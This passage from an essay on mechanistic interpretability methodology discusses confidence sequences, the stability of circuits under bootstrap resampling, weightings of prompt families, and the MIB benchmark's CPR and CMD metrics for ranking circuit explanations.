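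A confidence sequence lets a researcher stop testing whenever she likes. It gives an interval after every test, with at least a 95% probability that all of the intervals contain the true average. The simplest construction divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, which makes the intervals much wider. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval at a sample size fixed beforehand.

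Asiaee gets narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible value *m* of the true average, we imagine a gambler who bets before each test on whether the score will be above or below *m*. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If that happens, we can rule out *m*. For example, suppose *m* is 0.5, every test scores 1, and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.25. After 14 tests the gambler has 22.7 times the starting money, so we can rule out 0.5. The method needs few tests when scores vary little, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes that they could vary as much as the scale allows.

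Asiaee reports that the betting method needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the Hoeffding sequence. He tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, and all of them restored between 96% and 97% of the behaviour on average. To certify that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90%, the betting method needed 102 tests and the Hoeffding sequence 1,875. Because the saving is relative to another confidence sequence, it does not mean that researchers who now report only an average from a few thousand prompts could have run a tenth as many.

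The last step allows researchers to look for failures without changing what they are estimating. Suppose the stated intervention distribution is half mean ablation and half resample ablation. A circuit scores 0.9 under mean ablation and 0.6 under resample ablation, so the true average is 0.75. After a few failures, the researcher starts using resample ablation in 80% of her tests. The plain average of her results would drift to 0.66. To correct for this, she multiplies each score by the intervention's stated probability divided by the probability with which she actually chose it. That is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for mean ablation and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for resample ablation:

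0.2 × 2.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75

The multipliers could become very large if she almost stopped using one kind of intervention, so Asiaee requires her to keep drawing a fixed share of her tests from the stated distribution.

Choosing interventions adaptively did not save tests in his experiments. In one comparison, certifying a high score took 131 tests with adaptive sampling and 64 with random sampling. When the aim was to show that a poor explanation scored below 0.70, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling, though the adaptive sampler needed fewer tests in three of the five matched runs. The correction is still useful for searching for counterexamples and reporting a valid average from the same tests.

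### What a precise estimate leaves open

All of this establishes how close an estimate is to the average under the stated distributions. It leaves open which distributions to use, and Asiaee's experiments show how much that choice matters.

He simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits, reducing one layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. To test a simplified version, he ran it on one image and gave each remaining unit a set chance of taking its value from a second image. He then checked whether the original network gave the same answer after the corresponding swap. With 256 units and a 10% chance of a swap, about 26 units changed, and the network simplified by the best method matched the original's answer 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, about 128 units changed, and the same network matched only 69% of the time. None of the simplified networks reached 90% at that rate.

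The order of the methods also depended on the chance of a swap. With 128 units, merging units into combinations beat keeping the most variable units by 95.6% to 91.7% under the mild swaps. Under the severe swaps, merging scored 48.3% and keeping the most variable units scored 49.3%, a gap far smaller than the 4.6-point margin of error. The severe swaps also made the choice of metric matter. One network scored 0.674 on a metric that counts disagreements and 0.578 on one that compares whole probability distributions.

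Asiaee advises researchers to report results for a small family of intervention distributions, from weak to strong. He acknowledges that his method does not guarantee that the chosen metric captures the right notion of mechanism.

The comparison of circuits A and B combines statistical and substantive uncertainty. He recommends testing both explanations on the same prompts with the same interventions, because the difference between two scores often varies less than the scores do. At equal weights, B leads by only 0.025, and a Hoeffding interval narrow enough to exclude a tie would take about 11,800 shared prompts. At 70% P, A leads by 0.065, and excluding a tie would take about 1,750. At exactly 5/9 P, the two are tied, so no number of prompts would separate them.

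### How much circuits vary from sample to sample

A confidence sequence covers only the prompts used to test a circuit. The circuit also depends on the sample of prompts researchers used to search for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the circuit found changes when those prompts change.

Automatic searches usually start by scoring each connection on each prompt. The score is the change in the model's output when that connection alone takes its value from an altered prompt. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated these scores exactly and found that a connection's score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Exact calculation is slow, so most researchers use gradient-based approximations. With one of these, the variation was often larger than the average.

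They then repeated the search on three tasks (indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and completing a year with a later one) in GPT-2 small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They varied the prompts by bootstrapping, by drawing new datasets from the same source and by paraphrasing. The bootstrap makes a new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times for each model and task.

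Five combinations of model and task had results for all three methods. Averaged over these five, the overlap between circuits (the share of connections in either circuit that appear in both) and the error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's) were:

| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 43% | 38% |
| New datasets from the same source | 75% | 16% |
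| Paraphrases | 80% | 15% |

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. Méloux and colleagues take the bootstrap result as evidence that the average scores depend heavily on which prompts a small dataset contains, and suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap exceeds 80%. Of the eight combinations for which they give bootstrap figures, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold.

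Changing the search method could alter the circuit while barely changing its score. On the task about years, two variants of one search on the instruction-tuned Llama model produced circuits that shared less than 9% of their connections but had errors of 19% and 20%. This resembles the finding in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different-looking circuits can be interchangeable. The circuit also depended on the intervention. When the researchers altered prompts by adding random noise to the model's representation of the words, the search selected different connections at different noise strengths.

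The study did not test whether the ranking of two given circuits can reverse, but the variation it measured suggests that one easily could. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the circuit's error averaged 11% across bootstrap samples, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so two runs of the same search on different samples would typically differ by about 3 points. Error isn't the same measure as faithfulness, but if faithfulness varied as much, B's lead of 2.5 points at equal weights could disappear when one team repeated its search. A team that wants to claim its method finds deeper explanations should compare many circuits from each method, because the difference between a single pair may be due to luck.

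### Weightings in use

More prompts and repeated searches would reduce these errors, but someone still has to choose the weights. The common choices lead to different winners for A and B, and each has a typical weakness:

| Weighting | A | B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset as given (say 70% P) | 0.845 | 0.78 | The frequencies may have no rationale |
| Expected use (say 40% P) | 0.74 | 0.81 | Rare prompts barely count |
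| Equal weight per family | 0.775 | 0.80 | It depends on how one divides the prompts |
| Worst family | 0.60 | 0.75 | All other families are ignored |

Most published scores use the dataset as given and count each prompt equally. This weighting is easy to state and to fix beforehand, and anyone can rerun the same prompts. But the weights often reflect only how someone generated the data. If a researcher tests addition on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, both numbers have two digits in 81% of the pairs, so the average mostly reflects those pairs, whether or not anyone cares more about them.

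Weighting by expected use gives a better reason, and one that does not depend on which circuit wins. It also fits Woodward's reason for valuing invariance. But the weights change whenever use does, and they have the same defect as Haavelmo's persistence, because a circuit can score well just because the prompts that would break it have been rare so far.

Giving each family equal weight keeps large families from dominating small ones, but splitting P into two families gives P two thirds of the weight and puts A ahead, 0.833 to 0.783. Equal weighting is easier to defend when each family corresponds to a different way an explanation could go wrong.

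*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a good example. One of its tests checks whether researchers have located the part of an activation that represents, say, a city's country. They replace that part with the corresponding part from a run about another city. If the prompt about Paris asks for the country and the other city is Tokyo, the model should now answer "Japan". If the prompt asks for the continent, the answer should still be "Europe". Half of the prompts ask about the replaced attribute and half do not. Replacing the whole activation would tend to produce right answers on the first half and wrong answers on the second, and in the benchmark this crude method scored between 45% and 53% on average. Without the second half, it might have looked excellent. This reason for weighting the halves equally does not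 depend on which serious method does best.

Ranking by the worst family avoids numerical weights. It suits someone who needs a guarantee, because the worst family's score is also the lowest average that any weighting of the families could produce. But researchers still have to choose which families to include, and one strange family can determine the ranking. This problem is more serious for single prompts, since almost every circuit fails badly on some prompt. A limit that covers 95% of prompts, like the one that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate, is less sensitive to outliers. Ranking by the worst family can also favor a circuit whose range lies inside another's. Suppose one circuit scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0 on three families and another scores 0.95, 0.50 and 0.50. At a tolerance of 0.15, the first has the wider range, but the second has the better worst score.

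### Scores that add up circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues also had to decide how to treat circuits of different sizes, because a search method can return a larger or smaller circuit depending on where the researcher sets its threshold. They ask each method for ten circuits, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network's connections. They plot faithfulness *f* against the share of connections *k* and calculate two areas:

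CPR = ∫ *f*(C_k) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(C_k)| d*k*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and 0 is best. If a circuit's output is weighted more strongly toward the right answer than the full model's is, its CPR improves and its CMD gets worse.

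Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the components that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of components that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, repeats this advice.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components, even though it is supposed to reward this. Such methods include these components early because their effects are large, which lowers the faithfulness of their circuits and worsens their CMD. The objection seems right for small circuits, where harmful components can appear before the helpful ones that outweigh them. Some papers, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the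 Neuron Basis*, report CMD without CPR, so readers can't tell whether both would give the same ranking.

The score also weights circuit sizes unequally. The researchers have only ten points on the curve, so they join them with straight lines and add up the areas underneath. This gives each size a weight equal to half the distance between its neighbours. Circuits with 20% or more of the connections therefore get 85% of the total weight, including 25% for the whole network, which always scores 1. Circuits with 1% or less get 1.4% between them.

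Suppose one method's circuits score 0.9 at every size short of the whole network, while another's score 0 at sizes up to 5% and 1 from 10% upwards. Their CMDs are 0.075 and 0.074, so the second method ranks slightly better, although its small circuits recover none of the behaviour. The ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but CMD measures area on a linear one. On a logarithmic scale, the first method would rank far better, with about 0.10 against 0.62.

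The circuits researchers want to read are often small. Méloux and colleagues count 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 small. When they varied several search settings at once on the task about years, only 464 of these connections (1.4%) appeared in any of the 330 circuits they found.

The benchmark does well on openness. Mueller and colleagues publish the sizes and the formula, and they score submissions on a private test set, so nobody can adjust a method after seeing the results. Independence is less clear, because every evaluation uses resample ablation with fixed replacement prompts. They have a separate reason for this choice, since components then take only values they would have on some real input, but it also favours circuits found with the same ablation. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, one search had a CMD of 0.03 with resample ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation, a difference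 they say they expected. The scores also compare search methods, each of which supplies ten circuits, so they don't measure how deep any one circuit's explanation is.

### Ranking only where the weightings agree

Researchers can state a set of weightings they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. They then rank one circuit above another only if the first has the higher average under every weighting in the set, and report the remaining pairs as unranked.

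Suppose two teams agree that P should have between 60% and 80% of the weight. A leads B by 0.02 at 60% and by 0.11 at 80%, and the lead changes linearly with the weight, so A leads throughout the range and ranks first. If the teams can agree only on a range from 40% to 70%, A and B are unranked, because B leads when P's weight is below 5/9. Agreeing only that P matters more than Q isn't enough either, because P could have 51% of the weight.

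Checking the extreme weightings is still enough with more than two families. If each of three families must get at least 20% of the weight, the three extremes each give 60% to one family and 20% to each of the others. Any permitted weighting is a mixture of these, so a circuit that leads at all three leads at every permitted weighting.

A set with a single weighting ranks every pair except ties. A set with every possible weighting ranks A above B only if A does better on every family, for much the same reason that all monotone measures agree on a ranking only when one range includes the other. Sets between these extremes vary in how many pairs they rank. The rankings are always consistent, because if A beats B and B beats a third circuit, C, under every weighting in the set, then A beats C too.

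For an unranked pair, the most useful thing to report is the weight at which the order flips. A reader who cares mainly about P can rank the pair from the statement "A ranks first if P has more than 56% of the weight" without accepting anyone else's set of weights. Like the scores, this weight is an estimate. If each of the four scores for A and B could be wrong by 0.02, the order might flip anywhere between 47% and 64%.

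Two of the benchmark's best search methods use integrated gradients, one on the model's inputs and the other on its activations. Mueller and colleagues report both methods for 11 combinations of task and model. The activation method has the lower, and so better, CMD in four, the input method in three, and the other four are tied to two decimal places. But the input method is far ahead on science questions in Llama 3.1, at 0.11 against 0.30 on the easy set and 0.22 against 0.37 on the hard one. With equal weights for all 11 combinations, the input method averages 0.068 and the activation method 0.095. The activation method leads only if the two sets of science questions together have less than about 3% of the weight, with the other nine combinations sharing the rest equally. Few people would choose such a weighting unless they had no interest in the science questions, so it is reasonable to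 call the input method better on this measure.

One could object that choosing the set is as arbitrary as choosing a single weighting. A team could draw its set narrowly enough to exclude 5/9 and announce a clear winner. But the set's boundaries are visible, so a critic can ask why 60% is reasonable and 55% is not. A team that is unsure can widen its set, but it will then rank fewer pairs.

### The interpreter's aims

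Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that no explanation of a network is best for everyone. The best one depends on the concepts a person already has, since she has to be able to understand it, and on what she wants to do with it. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour in a critical system requires a much more precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one also needs a metric that defines precision.

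On this view, some disagreements about whether A or B is better have no answer beyond which one suits a given purpose. A researcher who wants to monitor a model that receives mostly P prompts should prefer A, and one who needs a circuit that never fails badly should prefer B.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network contains its own explanation of its behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs on its internal representations. They call this the ur-explanation and argue that there is only one. In their sense, a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's activations at each layer as well as its answers. How well it does so does not depend on anyone's aims, so one could reply that the better of two circuits is the one closer to the network's own explanation.

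This reply gives a good reason to look beyond outputs, but it doesn't remove the need for weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a distribution of data, and A might match the network's activations more closely on P while B matches them more closely on Q. Which explanation is closer overall depends on how we weight P and Q and how we measure distance between activations.

Their argument for the ur-explanation adapts a defence of scientific realism, on which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They say that a network's success on new inputs would likewise be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world, and that an account that predicts activations well probably captures what the network is doing. This supports the claim that a successful account is approximately right more clearly than the claim that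 only one account could be. The earlier study by Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fitted the same tiny network, which is a reason to be cautious about uniqueness, at least when researchers rely on the field's usual tests.

People can be wrong about a ranking even if their aims decide it, because they can choose a weighting that doesn't serve those aims. For example, someone who needs a guarantee makes a mistake if she ranks circuits by their average score on last year's prompts. She can also be wrong about the scores, which don't depend on her aims.

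Readers of a published circuit have different aims, so researchers can serve them best by reporting the score for each prompt family and each kind of ablation alongside any average. A reader can apply her own weights to the four scores for A and B, but she can't recover those scores from the averages, 0.775 and 0.80.
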